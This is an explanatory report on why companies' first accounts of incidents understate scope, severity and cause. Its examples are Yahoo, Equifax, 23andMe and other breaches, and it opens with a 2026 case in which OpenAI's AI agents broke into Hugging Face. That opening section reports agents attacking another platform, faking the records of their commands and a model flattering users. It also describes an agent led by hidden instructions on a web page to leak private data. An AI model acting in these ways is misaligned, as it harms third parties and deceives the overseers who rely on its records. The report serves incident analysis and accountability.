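# Why first reports of AI safety incidents tend to understate scope and cause

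## First incident reports and how they go wrong

When something goes wrong with an AI system, the company that built or runs it usually holds the records, so the public depends on that company for the first detailed account. Later accounts can be very different. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI said that "a combination of OpenAI models" it had been testing for hacking ability had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Five weeks later, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which found that about 700 AI agents had taken part in the attack.

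Both statements are accurate, because OpenAI counted models and METR counted agents, and one model can run as hundreds of agents at once. But nobody could have inferred the figure of 700 from the July wording, and journalists assumed small numbers. Axios ran an early story titled *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). In late August, the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) contrasted the new figure with the earlier belief that "one or two agents" were involved.

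An agent is an AI model that takes a series of actions with software tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to complete a task. An evaluation is a test of a model's abilities or behaviour. Developers often run evaluations before release with some safeguards off to measure the most the model can do. A transcript is the stored record of the instructions the model received, what it wrote and what it did during a run. The chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes before it acts, and it may not reflect what drives the action.

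A first report is the earliest account of an incident that the responsible organisation gives to the public, a regulator or the people affected. A revision is any later change to that account, upward or downward, by the organisation or by outsiders.

### What a first report can understate

The Hugging Face case was about scope, meaning how many people, systems, events or agents an incident involved, and over what period. Severity is how bad the effects were for those involved. In January 2021 the American bank Flagstar correctly told investors that a cyberattack had disrupted its services. It also said it had "no evidence of unauthorized access to customer information". But according to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, the bank had learned the day before that the attackers had taken names, account balances and social security numbers. Debevoise's *Lessons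 Learned* (2025), a law firm's review of such filings, recounts the case.

A report can also get the cause wrong or leave it out, sometimes because nobody knows it yet. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives the example of an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter its users. Afterwards, OpenAI could only hypothesize that several training changes may have caused the flattery in combination, though each had looked beneficial on its own.

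That leaves the company's prior knowledge, meaning the warnings its staff had seen before the incident. This often matters most for legal liability, and in principle it should be the quickest thing to establish, because the evidence is in the company's own alerts and messages. In practice, a warning can be recorded without the people in charge understanding it. In its August technical report, OpenAI dated a relevant security alert to June 27, but said the leaders of its incident response had not grasped the significance of the early signs.

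### Who reports, to whom and how fast

A first report may come from the system's developer, which builds it, or its deployer, which puts it to use. For a chatbot, these are often the same company. Sometimes the victim publishes before either. Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) five days before OpenAI published, and before finishing its own assessment.

AI companies often have little obligation to tell the general public about an incident. The technology newsletter Platformer pointed out that OpenAI had no legal duty to publish as much detail about the break-in as it did. Many companies make no statement at all. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, began tagging official replies from developers and deployers in 2023. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) found such a reply for only 5.8% of the incidents added since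 then.

Since December 2023, the SEC has required listed companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material (important to investors). The deadline runs from that decision rather than from discovery, but the first 26 companies to file still disclosed quickly, a median of 4.5 business days after detection. The rule also allows for incomplete first filings. A company that lacks a required fact when it files must amend the filing within four business days of learning it.

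All 50 US states require companies to tell people when their data has been lost, according to the National Association of Attorneys General, and some states also require notice to the attorney general. The Washington State Attorney General's Office takes its figures for affected residents from the breached organisations' notices, so if an organisation's first count is too low, the official statistic is also too low until somebody corrects it.

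These deadlines are set in days, but METR acknowledges that a full inquiry into an AI agent's misbehaviour could take weeks or months, according to the AI news site The Decoder. METR suggests narrower early inquiries that would release the basic facts sooner.

### How a count can triple without new harm

A confirmed count is the number of cases investigators have actually found so far. It is a minimum, and it depends on two things besides the true number. Coverage is the share of the relevant records that investigators have examined. The detection rate is the share of real cases in those records that they recognise. Leaving false alarms aside,

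confirmed count = true number × coverage × detection rate.

Suppose attackers got into 1,000 accounts. After a week, investigators have read 30% of the logs and recognised 80% of the break-ins recorded in them, so they report 1,000 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 240 accounts. A month later they have read 90% of the logs, still recognising 80% of the break-ins, and they report 720. The count has tripled even though the investigators reported honestly both times and the attackers got into no more accounts.

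The calculation also works in reverse, since dividing 240 by 0.3 and then by 0.8 gives 1,000. A company that knows how much it has read, and can roughly judge how much its reviewers miss, can therefore estimate the true number in the first week. If every affected account had the same independent 24% chance of being found, the estimate would fall between roughly 890 and 1,110 about 95% of the time. Publishing only "240" is a choice, even though the number is correct, because the company could have written "at least 240", stated its coverage, or given the estimate.

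Leaving out the estimate is defensible because dividing the count by the share of logs read works only if those logs resemble the rest, and investigators tend to begin where the alarm went off. If the first 30% of the logs held 60% of the affected accounts, the count would be 480 and the division would give 1,600, twice the true total of 800.

In the Hugging Face inquiry, METR first worked with roughly 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion, so they were not a random sample. To estimate their coverage, METR took random messages from the board the agents had used to communicate and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. OpenAI repeated the exercise on a larger sample and estimated coverage at roughly 30%. For the final set of about 1,300 transcripts, METR estimated it at well over 95%. Investigators can therefore measure coverage long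 before they have read everything. The detection rate is harder to measure. METR's automated search flagged 96 transcripts in which agents had faked the record of a command, and METR then came across several more that the search had missed.

### Missing evidence and self-interest

The innocent explanation for low first reports is that investigators did not yet have all the evidence. In 2017, the cybersecurity news site Dark Reading explained that outsiders who discover a breach by finding stolen data have found only a sample of what was taken. It added that attackers hide their tracks and companies routinely clear old log files, so little evidence may remain when a breach is discovered late. Quartz, a business news site, had observed in 2015 that organisations announce a preliminary number and then continue investigating, which they usually signal with phrases like "our investigation currently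 indicates".

First reports may also understate an incident because the company, out of self-interest, gives the smallest account its evidence allows. Duo, a security company, presented both views of a growing breach: investigators need time to map the affected systems, but one critic thought the pattern looked like a way to exploit the public's fatigue with breach news. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) apply to AI incidents a theory from research on corporate crises. It sorts responses into denial (which includes scapegoating), diminishing (excuses and justifications) and rebuilding (apology and compensation). They argue that denial, besides protecting a reputation, delays the information regulators and courts need to limit the harm.

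If missing evidence alone explained the errors in first reports, we would expect errors in both directions, with some estimates too high and some accounts making the company look worse than it deserved. Some first estimates are too high. For example, AT&T lowered its count of people affected by a data leak from 73 million to about 51 million, according to EnigmaSoft's *AT&T's Data Breach Initial Report of 73 Million Impacted*. If self-interest played a part, errors would tend to favor the company on every count, with fewer victims, milder effects, someone else at fault and no prior warning. Corrections would also follow a lawsuit or a regulator's letter more often than the discovery of new logs.

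Statements about cause and prior knowledge are better than victim counts for distinguishing honest errors from self-serving ones. A confirmed count almost always rises as coverage grows, so even an honest company that published minimums would revise its count upward repeatedly. Errors about cause or prior knowledge have no such built-in direction, but they can still be hard to interpret. One of the 26 companies in Debevoise's review first blamed a foreign state for its breach and later corrected this to a criminal gang. That could have been an honest mistake, but blaming a foreign state also makes a company look better than blaming a gang.

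A company's first report is better judged against the information it had that day than by the direction of later revisions. Flagstar does badly on this comparison, with a gap of only one day between the information and the report. Confusion may still be part of the explanation, because the bank had given the people who decided on disclosure no guidance on how to judge what was material, although they were getting regular updates, according to the SEC's order. Flagstar paid $3.5 million without admitting or denying the findings.

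The two explanations can also reinforce each other. A company decides how many people read the logs, how long to keep them and whether outsiders may see them. Evidence may be missing because the company preferred not to collect it, so what the company could have known matters as well as what it knew.

### Which revisions people hear about

Journalists write about a breach that turns out to be ten times larger than first reported, but they have nothing to write when the first report holds up. Downward revisions go unreported too. In 2014 thieves took patient files from a shed behind a doctor's office in Jersey City, and the first story put the number of patients at 40,000. Two days later the doctor cut the estimate to between 5,000 and 10,000, and the federal health department's list then showed 20,000. *Estimate in haste, repent in leisure?* (2014), a post on a breach-news blog, complained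 that most sites that had carried the first figure never updated it.

Complete sets of filings are less alarming than famous cases. Of Debevoise's 26 companies, 13 amended their first report, but only two used an amendment to disclose a material impact they had not identified at first; seven had identified one from the start. Many of the amendments filled gaps. Nine companies described the stolen or targeted data only in an amendment, while six did so in their first report. Two in 26 probably understates the problem, because several early filers were reporting incidents they did not consider material, a practice the SEC discouraged in May 2024, and because a company can lose many people's data without a material effect on its own business.

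No comparable figure exists for AI. The incident databases draw on press coverage. Popchanovska and colleagues used 9,705 entries from three of them, with one media article per entry, so their data cannot show whether an account later changed. There is also a bias in the other direction, because a first report that makes an incident look trivial may discourage anyone from checking it, and the understatement is then accepted as accurate. OpenAI's own August report gave no number of agents, as the Washington Examiner noted, although the company confirmed METR's number. If OpenAI had not given METR access, the July account might never have been corrected. Well-known cases can show that first reports sometimes understate incidents, and how, but not how often.

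### When a company blames the user

An incomplete cause is a real contributing cause that someone presents as the whole explanation, and it is hard to rebut because it is true. Ezell and colleagues describe an AI agent's failure as the result of a chain that runs from design choices, through the circumstances of use, to the agent's own error. Suppose an agent reads a web page with hidden instructions and sends a user's private data to a stranger. The malicious page and the developer's failure to screen what the agent reads are both causes. If the developer mentions only the page, it leaves out the cause it controls.

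Blaming the user is a convenient but incomplete explanation, and the public is ready to accept it. In interviews for *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025), participants considered scenarios in which an AI system behaved badly, and in every scenario some of them blamed the user. More experienced participants often pointed to poor prompting, while others held the programmer responsible.

Whether it is fair to blame the user depends on whether the user's conduct was foreseeable, who could have prevented the harm most easily, and who held the evidence. Richards and colleagues likewise list foreseeability and preventability among the factors that decide what response a company owes. Ezell and colleagues mention an agent with remote access to a user's computer that altered the system until the machine no longer worked. Suppose the developer of such an agent blamed the user for granting access.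 The developer could foresee that, because granting access is how people use agents. The developer could also prevent the harm more easily, by building in a confirmation step before any system change, whereas every user would have to watch every command. These answers would change if the user had turned that step off after a clear warning.

People can check a first report only if they have access to the evidence. A user whose own machine keeps the log can show what instructions the agent received, but one whose transcripts are stored on the company's servers has to take the company's word. Ezell and colleagues want developers and deployers to retain activity logs, including the chain of thought, and give them to incident investigators on request.

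## Yahoo, Equifax and other breaches whose victim counts changed

Companies have been announcing data breaches, and correcting those announcements, for about two decades. The largest cases have several dated victim counts to compare, and a regulator or legislature later made the company explain how it arrived at them.

### What Yahoo knew about the 2014 breach

Yahoo, then one of the world's largest internet companies, announced two separate thefts of user data in 2016. In September it reported that hackers had taken data from at least 500 million accounts in late 2014. In December it reported that someone had taken data from more than one billion accounts in August 2013. Only the December figure later changed, rising in October 2017 to three billion, which was every account that existed at the time of the theft.

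People often confuse Yahoo's two breaches. In the Senate Commerce Committee's hearing record, *Protecting Consumers in the Era of Major Data Breaches* (2019), the committee's chairman asks how 500 million "jumped up to 3 billion". Marissa Mayer, Yahoo's former chief executive, explains that the 500 million figure came from the other breach.

The 500 million figure still stood at that hearing, in November 2017, but a securities filing had already corrected the impression the September 2016 report gave of when Yahoo found out. In its *Notice of Data Breach*, sent to users from September 22, 2016, Yahoo credited the discovery to "a recent investigation". Seven weeks later, Hackett (2016) reported in *Yahoo Knew About the Breach in 2014* that Yahoo had acknowledged in the filing that it had identified the intruder in late 2014.

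The most detailed account of what staff knew comes from an order the SEC issued in April 2018. By then Yahoo had sold its operating business to Verizon, a telecommunications company, and renamed the remainder Altaba, which attached the order to a public filing (Altaba, 2018). According to the SEC, Yahoo's security team had determined by December 2014 that hackers associated with Russia had copied database files holding the personal data of at least 108 million users. The team thought the hackers had probably taken the whole database, which covered billions of users. The hackers had also got into the email accounts of 26 people targeted for their connections to Russia. Yahoo notified only those 26 people.

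In December 2014, Yahoo had confirmed 108 million victims and suspected that the total was in the billions. It didn't give the public either figure for the next 21 months.

Accounts differ on how much of this Yahoo's senior managers knew. Yahoo's *Form 10-K*, the annual report it filed in March 2017, summarizes an investigation by a committee of its board. The committee found that senior executives and lawyers knew in 2014 that a state-sponsored hacker had got into certain accounts. It could not establish how well anyone outside the security team understood that the hacker had copied the database. It did not conclude that anyone had intentionally suppressed the information, but found that the lawyers had known enough to inquire further and had not done so. The SEC, however, found that within days the head of security had sent senior managers and lawyers several reports that hackers had stolen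 the data of hundreds of millions of users.

Neither version is neutral. Yahoo published the committee's findings while facing about 43 proposed consumer class actions, according to The Register's *Yahoo! knew! 2014! data! breach! was! severe!, but! failed! to! respond! properly!* (2017). The SEC's findings come from a settlement in which the company neither admitted nor denied them. But the committee and the SEC both found that the security team understood the breach and that the people responsible for disclosure did not follow up. The board withheld Mayer's 2016 bonus, and the company's general counsel resigned without a payment.

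Through 2015 and early 2016, the security team saw the same hackers going after the user database. By June 2016, a new head of security had concluded that state hackers had probably stolen the whole database over several intrusions, and had told at least one senior manager. Yahoo was then negotiating the sale to Verizon for about $4.83 billion. When Verizon asked about past breaches, Yahoo supplied a spreadsheet showing four minor ones. In the sale agreement that July, Yahoo stated that it knew of no breach likely to do material harm to the business.

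The day after the September announcement, Yahoo's market value fell by nearly $1.3 billion. Verizon later negotiated a 7.25% cut in the purchase price, worth $350 million. Those sums give a rough idea of what Yahoo stood to lose by disclosing the breach before it had a buyer.

The SEC (2018) announced a $35 million penalty because Yahoo had misled investors. It objected to Yahoo's annual and quarterly reports from 2014 to mid-2016, which described a large breach as something that might happen, and to the statement in the sale agreement. It also found that Yahoo had no adequate procedure for getting the security team's reports to the people who decided on disclosure. It described the conduct as negligent and did not penalise Yahoo for the 500 million figure. The September report's account of the scope has held up. Its phrase "a recent investigation" may have been literally true, since Yahoo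 did investigate in 2016, but users would naturally have taken it to mean that Yahoo had only just found out about the breach.

### How one billion Yahoo accounts became three billion

Yahoo learned of the 2013 theft in November 2016, when law enforcement gave it files that a third party claimed were Yahoo user data. Forensic experts hired by Yahoo found that the data appeared genuine, and after further analysis they concluded that the thief had taken data from a much broader set of accounts. In its *Notice of Data Breach* (2016), dated December 14, Yahoo put the number at more than one billion and said it had "not been able to identify the intrusion associated with this theft".

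That admission matters more than the number because investigators who cannot find the intrusion do not know which systems the thief reached or for how long, so they cannot estimate what share of the theft they have seen. Mayer told the senators that the failure to find the intrusion caused some of the gaps in Yahoo's information.

Verizon completed its purchase in June 2017. Zacharia (2017), Verizon's chief privacy officer, testified that the company then obtained new information from a third party and reviewed it with the same forensic experts Yahoo had used. They concluded that the theft had reached all of the roughly three billion accounts, and Yahoo began notifying the additional users within a week. Yahoo (2017) was slightly more cautious in its own notice, writing that all accounts "were likely affected".

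Yahoo's undercount seems to have come from missing evidence. The same experts revised their conclusion when they received new material, and Yahoo quickly published the new figure. The companies say Yahoo had also made users reset old passwords in 2016, even those it thought were unaffected, which limited the damage from the undercount.

Yahoo had reason to suspect a larger number from the start. Six months before the December notice, its head of security had concluded that hackers had probably stolen the entire database. "More than one billion" is compatible with that because it is a minimum, but a user who did not receive a notice would still have assumed that their account was safe. Yahoo could accurately have written that it was unable to rule out the theft of every account.

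One can argue for leaving such a sentence out, since the security chief's conclusion was a judgement about several intrusions and might have been wrong. At the same Senate hearing, Zacharia also warned against notifying customers so often that they stop paying attention. His warning is a good argument against sending a separate notice for every suspicion, but a weaker one against adding a caveat to a notice that Yahoo was publishing anyway.

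The holders of about two billion accounts waited nearly ten more months to learn that the 2013 theft had included them. Their passwords were less well protected than most of those stolen in 2014. Yahoo had scrambled the passwords taken in 2013 with MD5, an older method, and most of those taken in 2014 with bcrypt, which is harder to crack.

The three billion figure is a count of accounts, not people. The SEC put Yahoo's users at over a billion, so many of the accounts were presumably second or abandoned ones.

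### Equifax found more people in the same stolen data

Equifax, one of the three main American credit reporting agencies, noticed suspicious activity on its network on July 29, 2017. Four days later its lawyers brought in Mandiant, a firm that investigates break-ins. The investigators found only later in August that the hackers might have reached a database table holding a large amount of personal information. Equifax announced the breach on September 7 and put the number of victims at 143 million Americans, according to Nextgov's *Yahoo and Equifax Just Proved that You Can Never Trust the First*, an article comparing first and later counts in several breaches.

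On October 2, Equifax (2017) announced that Mandiant had completed its forensic work and that the number of potential victims had risen by 2.5 million to 145.5 million. Hackett (2017) reported in *Equifax Underestimated by 2.5 Million the Number of Potential Breach Victims* that Mandiant had found no new attacker activity and no access to further databases. The count rose because the investigators had finished analysing a theft they already knew about.

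The next increase came from linking records. On March 1, 2018, Equifax (2018) added about 2.4 million Americans whose names and partial driver's licence numbers the hackers had taken. Equifax had not notified them earlier because the hackers had not taken their Social Security numbers along with the licence data. A common name and part of a licence number can be too little to identify someone, so Equifax matched the stolen data to fuller records, using company records that the hackers had not stolen and help from an outside data provider. AP's *Equifax finds additional 2.4 million impacted by 2017 breach* (2018) put the new total at roughly 147.9 million.

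The last US figure was therefore only 3.4% above the first, so the first count was good for a breach of this size. It still left out nearly five million people, about half of whom were not added until almost six months later.

Equifax explained the cause less well. Richard Smith, its former chief executive, had told Congress that the company failed to fix a known software flaw because one employee did not act and a scan then missed the error. At the November hearing he said that a government warning on March 8 was followed by an internal email on March 9 and a failed scan on March 15. The committee's chairman asked why a company that specialised in sensitive data had depended on one employee. Smith replied that the scanner was the backup. The employee's mistake was only part of the cause, since Equifax's management had decided how many checks there would be on that employee's work.

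### The Canadian count fell, then rose

Equifax at first thought the breach affected only American consumers. Shortly before the September announcement, it discovered that the hackers had also accessed data on some people in Canada and the United Kingdom. Equifax Canada (2017) estimated that the hackers may have accessed the data of about 100,000 Canadians, and warned that the information might change. On October 2 the company cut the figure to about 8,000.

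The count then grew again when Equifax Canada added 11,670 Canadian credit card numbers that the hackers may have reached, in its *Cybersecurity Incident & Important Consumer Information*. If each card belonged to a different person, and none of them was among the 8,000, the total is 19,670, more than double the October figure and about a fifth of the original estimate.

Equifax's first estimate of 100,000 Canadian victims was too high, so the company did not always choose the smallest number it could defend. But it had already announced 143 million American victims, and another 100,000 in Canada could hardly have made its position much worse. The Canadian estimate is therefore decent evidence that Equifax was honestly uncertain, but weaker evidence than it would be if all the victims had been Canadian.

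### Second data sets, placeholders and mailboxes

Some counts grow because investigators find that the attackers also took other data. Target, an American retailer, announced in December 2013 that hackers had taken data on 40 million payment cards. Three weeks later it announced the theft of another 70 million customer records. Nextgov adds these together to get 110 million, but a customer could be in both sets. Even if each card had a different owner, the number of people affected could have been anywhere from about 70 million to 110 million. Home Depot, another retailer, lost 56 million card numbers and then reported the theft of 53 million customers' contact details, so its two figures could also overlap.

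In June 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management, which keeps records on federal employees, reported the theft of 4.2 million people's records. In July it reported a second theft, of 21.5 million people's background-check records. Nextgov gives the total as 25.7 million. Officials gave 22.1 million, counting the about 3.6 million people in both sets only once.

A first report can also give a placeholder, a nominal figure that an organisation files to meet a deadline before it has a count. Change Healthcare, which processes medical claims for much of the American health system, suffered a ransomware attack in February 2024. That July it reported 500 affected people to the US health department, the minimum for the department's category of large breaches. It raised the number to 100 million in October and to about 190 million in January 2025. Only the rise from 100 million to 190 million is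 evidence of how well the company could estimate, because the 500 was not an attempt at a count.

In 2018, hackers got into the email accounts of employees in Ramsey County, Minnesota. The county first reported about 600 affected clients and later about 118,000. A mailbox has no list of the people whose information it holds, so reviewers have to open messages and attachments, such as scanned forms and spreadsheets, to find names and case details.

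Coupang, South Korea's largest online retailer, made one of the steepest revisions of recent years. In November 2025 it reported that an intruder had gained access to about 4,500 customer accounts. Nine days later it raised the figure to 33.7 million. In December it announced that the suspect, a former employee, had kept data from only about 3,000 accounts, and South Korean officials objected that their own inquiry had not confirmed this. Both later figures can be correct, because 33.7 million is the number of accounts the intruder could see and 3,000 is the number whose data he saved, but a company can make a breach look smaller by switching from the first measure to the second.

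| Breach | First figure | Last figure | Ratio | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo, 2014 theft | at least 500 million accounts | unchanged | 1.0 | none |
| Yahoo, 2013 theft | more than 1 billion accounts | 3 billion accounts | up to 3.0 | nearly 10 months |
| Equifax, United States | 143 million people | 147.9 million people | 1.03 | nearly 6 months |
| Equifax, Canada | 100,000 people | 8,000 people, plus 11,670 card numbers | 0.08 to 0.2 | under a month for the cut to 8,000 |
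| Target | 40 million cards | 70 to 110 million people | 1.8 to 2.8 | 22 days |
| Adobe (software) | 3 million records | 38 million records | 12.7 | 26 days |
| Office of Personnel Management | 4.2 million people | 22.1 million people | 5.3 | 35 days |
| Change Healthcare | 100 million people, after a placeholder of 500 | about 190 million people | 1.9 | 3 months |
| Coupang | 4,500 accounts | 33.7 million accounts | about 7,500 | 9 days |

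### Why investigators cannot simply count the victims

According to Dark Reading, a third party discovers the breach in about a quarter of cases, and investigators have to start from a sample, as Yahoo's did with the police files. Dark Reading also says Yahoo's round numbers suggest extrapolation, since few companies store their users in blocks of exactly 500 million or a billion.

A company that finds an intruder itself may still see only part of what happened. An attacker can log in as one employee to open one file and as another to open the next, so an investigator who traces only the first login will undercount the stolen files. The longer the attacker stays, the more logins there are to trace and the more likely it is that routine deletion has removed some of the logs. The Equifax hackers had access from mid-May through July. Yahoo confirmed the 2013 theft more than three years later.

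When logs are missing, a company has to choose what to assume, so its first count may be too high or too low. Suppose a hacker reached a server that held the records of a million people, and the surviving logs show that the hacker copied 50,000 records. A cautious company would report that the incident may involve a million people, while another would report 50,000 and add that it has no evidence of further theft. Both statements are true, but if the missing logs turn up, the first company may have to lower its number and the second may have to raise it. Wording such as "potential access", which Equifax used in Canada, usually reflects the cautious approach.

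Even a complete copy of the stolen data may not give an accurate count of victims. The same person can appear under a maiden name, an old address or a second account, which inflates the total until somebody removes the duplicates. Some entries are unusable. Equifax could not tell senators how many older people the breach had affected, because the birth dates in the stolen data were self-reported or were not dates at all, and it gave 1/1/1111 as an example.

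Unstructured files, such as emails and scanned letters, tend to make early victim counts too low. Equifax, for example, lost dispute documents with identifying information on more than 180,000 Americans. The count rises as a company reads more of these files, and the company can measure its progress because it knows how many are left.

### National Public Data, where outsiders overestimated

Outsiders can overestimate the size of a breach, particularly when they rely on the thief's claims. In April 2024 a hacker offered for sale 2.9 billion records from National Public Data, a company that sold background checks. By August a lawsuit and many news stories had described these as the records of 2.9 billion people. The hacker had advertised the data as covering the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom, which together have fewer than 500 million inhabitants. The file had many rows for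 the same person, such as one for each past address.

Outsiders had overestimated the number of people affected, but the company's own figure was probably too low. It told Maine's attorney general that the breach affected 1.3 million people. When it filed for bankruptcy that October, it referred to hundreds of millions who might be affected.

Thieves selling data have a reason to exaggerate, as do lawyers seeking a large class of claimants. Their figures need the same checks as a company's: what was counted, who counted it and whether anyone removed duplicates.

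### How often counts change, and in which direction

Nextgov called growing victim counts "a verifiable pattern" based on six breaches, all of whose counts had grown. Just before the article appeared, Equifax had revised its American and Canadian counts on the same day. The article included the American increase of less than 2% but left out the Canadian decrease of 92%.

Debevoise's review avoids that kind of selection because it included every early filer. Its figure is for amended reports, though, and an amendment doesn't necessarily change the victim count.

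The best data for a better estimate may be in the Data Breach Chronology, a database maintained by the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, a consumer privacy organisation. The Clearinghouse's *The Data Breach Chronology Now Tracks Vendors, Subtypes, and Almost 100,000 Breach* (2026) describes about 98,000 notices that organisations filed with 20 state attorneys general and the federal health department. The database groups notices about the same incident and includes the text of the notification letters. A researcher could take every incident from a given year, compare each organisation's first notice with its last, and count how many figures rose, fell or stayed the same.

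The group totals alone would not be enough, because they can rise even if no organisation changes its own figure. If hackers break into a payroll provider, for example, its clients may file 40 notices in 15 states over several months, and each notice adds to the total. A researcher would have to compare notices from the same organisation to the same state, and set aside placeholders. The lack of a second notice would still be ambiguous, because the organisation may have been right the first time or may have stopped looking.

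## 23andMe and the customers it blamed

In December 2023 the genetic testing company 23andMe announced that an attacker had got into about 14,000 customer accounts, or 0.1% of the total. Within days it confirmed that the attacker had used those accounts to obtain data on 6.9 million people, nearly half its customers. The first figure was correct but misleading, because it covered only the accounts the attacker had logged in to. The company's lawyers then blamed the breach on customers who had reused passwords.

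### How one account exposed hundreds of people

The attacker used credential stuffing, in which software takes usernames and passwords leaked from one website and tries them on another. Most attempts fail, but enough people reuse passwords to make it worthwhile. In the first half of May 2023, the attacker failed to log in about 183,000 times and succeeded about 10,000 times, according to the *Penalty Notice* (2025) from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator.

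Many of the accounts also showed other people's data. 23andMe's optional DNA Relatives feature matched customers who shared some DNA. Depending on the subscription, an account could show up to 1,500 or 5,000 of these relatives, with their names, predicted relationships and often their location, birth year and ancestry. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint investigation into a data breach at 23andMe* (2025), conducted with the ICO, puts the number of accounts entered at 18,222, about 30% more than the company had announced. The attacker copied about 5.5 million DNA Relatives profiles, or roughly 300 different people for each account entered, and the more limited family tree profiles of another 1.5 million people.

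California's attorney general sued in May 2026 and gave a different explanation for the spread. PPC Land (2026), a trade news site, summarises the complaint, which alleges that a coding error let the attacker request data on anyone who had joined DNA Relatives, related or not. If that is right, reused passwords got the attacker in, but a defect in 23andMe's own software multiplied the harm. The arithmetic can't settle the question. The feature could have exposed millions of people while working as designed, but relatives' lists overlap, and nobody has published by how much. A trial is unlikely to settle it either, because the parties signed a settlement in October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California Attorney General filed lawsuit against Chrome Holding Co and ChromeCo Inc* (2026). (Chrome is 23andMe's new name.)

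### What 23andMe told regulators and the public

| Date | Audience | What 23andMe reported |
|---|---|---|
| October 6, 2023 | Public | Someone had used recycled passwords to enter certain accounts |
| October 15 and 18 | UK and Canadian regulators | 1,103,647 customers affected |
| Late October | UK and Canadian regulators | 5,621,179 customers affected |
| December 1 | Investors and the public | About 14,000 accounts entered, and "a significant number of files" about other users |
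| December 2 to 5 | Journalists | 6.9 million people affected |
| December 4 | Canadian regulator | 6,984,430 customers affected, including some whose raw genetic data the attacker had reached |

23andMe appears to have raised its figure honestly during October. After the attacker advertised a second batch of data on October 17, the company spent about a week checking that it was genuine, then gave the regulators the larger number.

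The securities filing of December 1 is harder to defend. 23andMe had told regulators about 5.6 million customers five weeks earlier, yet it gave investors a precise percentage for the small group and no number for the large one. It also initially declined to tell the news site TechCrunch how many other users the breach had affected, though a spokesperson confirmed the figure late the next day. Slashdot's *23andMe Confirms Hackers Stole Ancestry Data on 6.9 Million Users* reproduces TechCrunch's account. A customer who read only the first announcement might have thought there was a one in a thousand chance that the attacker had their data, when the chance was nearly one in two.

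23andMe could have written "at least 5.6 million" in October or on Friday, December 1. In the company's defence, its forensic investigation finished only that Friday, and it may have wanted a final total before publishing one. The public also waited only a weekend for the correction.

The first reports also understated severity. An attacker who logs in with the right password can see whatever the customer can see, which at 23andMe included health reports and raw DNA data. 23andMe knew by October 5 that this was a credential stuffing attack, but its October reports to the two regulators mentioned only the DNA Relatives data. In December it told the Canadian regulator about "uninterpreted genotype information", but it did not confirm that this meant raw DNA data until February 2024, after the regulator asked. The owners of the accounts the attacker entered heard about it in January 2024, more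 than a month after 23andMe had identified them.

Some of the errors don't fit a self-serving pattern. 23andMe did not send the ICO its December update until June 2024 because someone had left the responsible employee off an email, and the ICO found no evidence that this was deliberate. 23andMe also lowered one important count, the number of people whose raw DNA data the attacker had downloaded. It first reported 18. The regulators thought its method too narrow and found more than 270 accounts with downloads that might have been the attacker's. The company then analysed them again and put the number at four, which the regulators have not verified. The number was uncertain because 23andMe's logs had recorded an invalid internet address for every download, so the company could not match downloads to the attacker directly.

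### The lawyers' letter and the case for it

By January 2024, customers were suing 23andMe, and its lawyers had written to a law firm representing some of them. Malwarebytes' *23andMe blames “negligent” breach victims, says it’s their own fault* (2024) quotes the lawyers' claim that users "negligently recycled and failed to update their passwords" after breaches elsewhere. Gizmodo reported that the lawyers concluded the incident did not result from any failure by 23andMe to maintain reasonable security. According to DIGIT, they also urged the other side to consider "the futility" of continuing.

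There is a good case for the company's position. The passwords did leak from other websites. When 23andMe checked the accounts the attacker had entered, it found that almost all had appeared in at least one earlier breach, according to PPC Land's summary of the complaint. Since 2019 it had offered customers multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password, such as a code from a phone. It told the regulators that it encouraged people to turn this on when they opened an account. The attacker got into no accounts that used it or that customers signed in to through Google or Apple. Any of the 18,222 account holders could therefore have kept the attacker out of their own account at no cost.

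The company also had reasons for leaving the choice to customers. It told the ICO that its customers tended to be older and less skilled with computers, so a compulsory check might have locked some of them out. UK law does not explicitly require one. The attack was hard to spot by the usual method of limiting logins from a single internet address, because the successful logins in May came from 7,813 addresses. The millions of relatives had agreed to show the same details to thousands of strangers, and 23andMe told the regulators it knew of nobody who had suffered actual harm.

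### Was it fair to blame the customers?

23andMe's case for blaming its customers was weak on foreseeability, prevention and evidence. Some people at the company had foreseen that customers would reuse passwords. In August 2023, two months before the company discovered the breach, its chief product officer wrote to colleagues of a "concern around users not managing their passwords well". Its chief security officer nevertheless told the regulators that the company had not considered credential stuffing a high risk. MyHeritage, a genealogy site and former partner of 23andMe, had lost the login details of 92 million users in 2017. According to the complaint, more than half of the accounts the attacker entered had appeared in the MyHeritage breach, and a senior member of 23andMe's security team had known about that breach since 2018.

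Prevention was also easier for the company than for its customers. About 78% of customers relied on a password alone, and only 0.2% had set up the company's own second check, which required a separate app. 23andMe required multi-factor authentication for employees but not for customers. It subscribed to a security service that could have compared customers' passwords with 847 million leaked ones, but it had not turned that feature on and instead used a list of 20,000 common passwords. It later told the regulators that the feature would not work with its website, but did not explain why. Its warnings about reusing passwords were on a help page and a blog, and it did not direct customers to them when they chose a password.

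The ICO received no evidence that 23andMe had tested its argument about older customers with a survey or trial, which weakens the argument. The company could also have offered codes by email, which are much easier to use than an app. It built that option in about a month after the breach and required it for everyone without stronger protection.

23andMe also held nearly all the evidence. It did not alert customers when an unfamiliar device logged in to their accounts, and it gave them no list of past logins to check.

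These points concern the people whose passwords the attacker used, who made up about 0.3% of those affected. The letter blamed password reuse, but whether the other 99.7% had reused passwords made no difference, because the attacker reached their data through other customers' accounts. By joining DNA Relatives, they arguably accepted the risk that other customers would see their details, but they had no way of knowing that only a password protected most of those customers' accounts. Password reuse was therefore only part of the cause of the break-ins.

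### The warnings 23andMe missed

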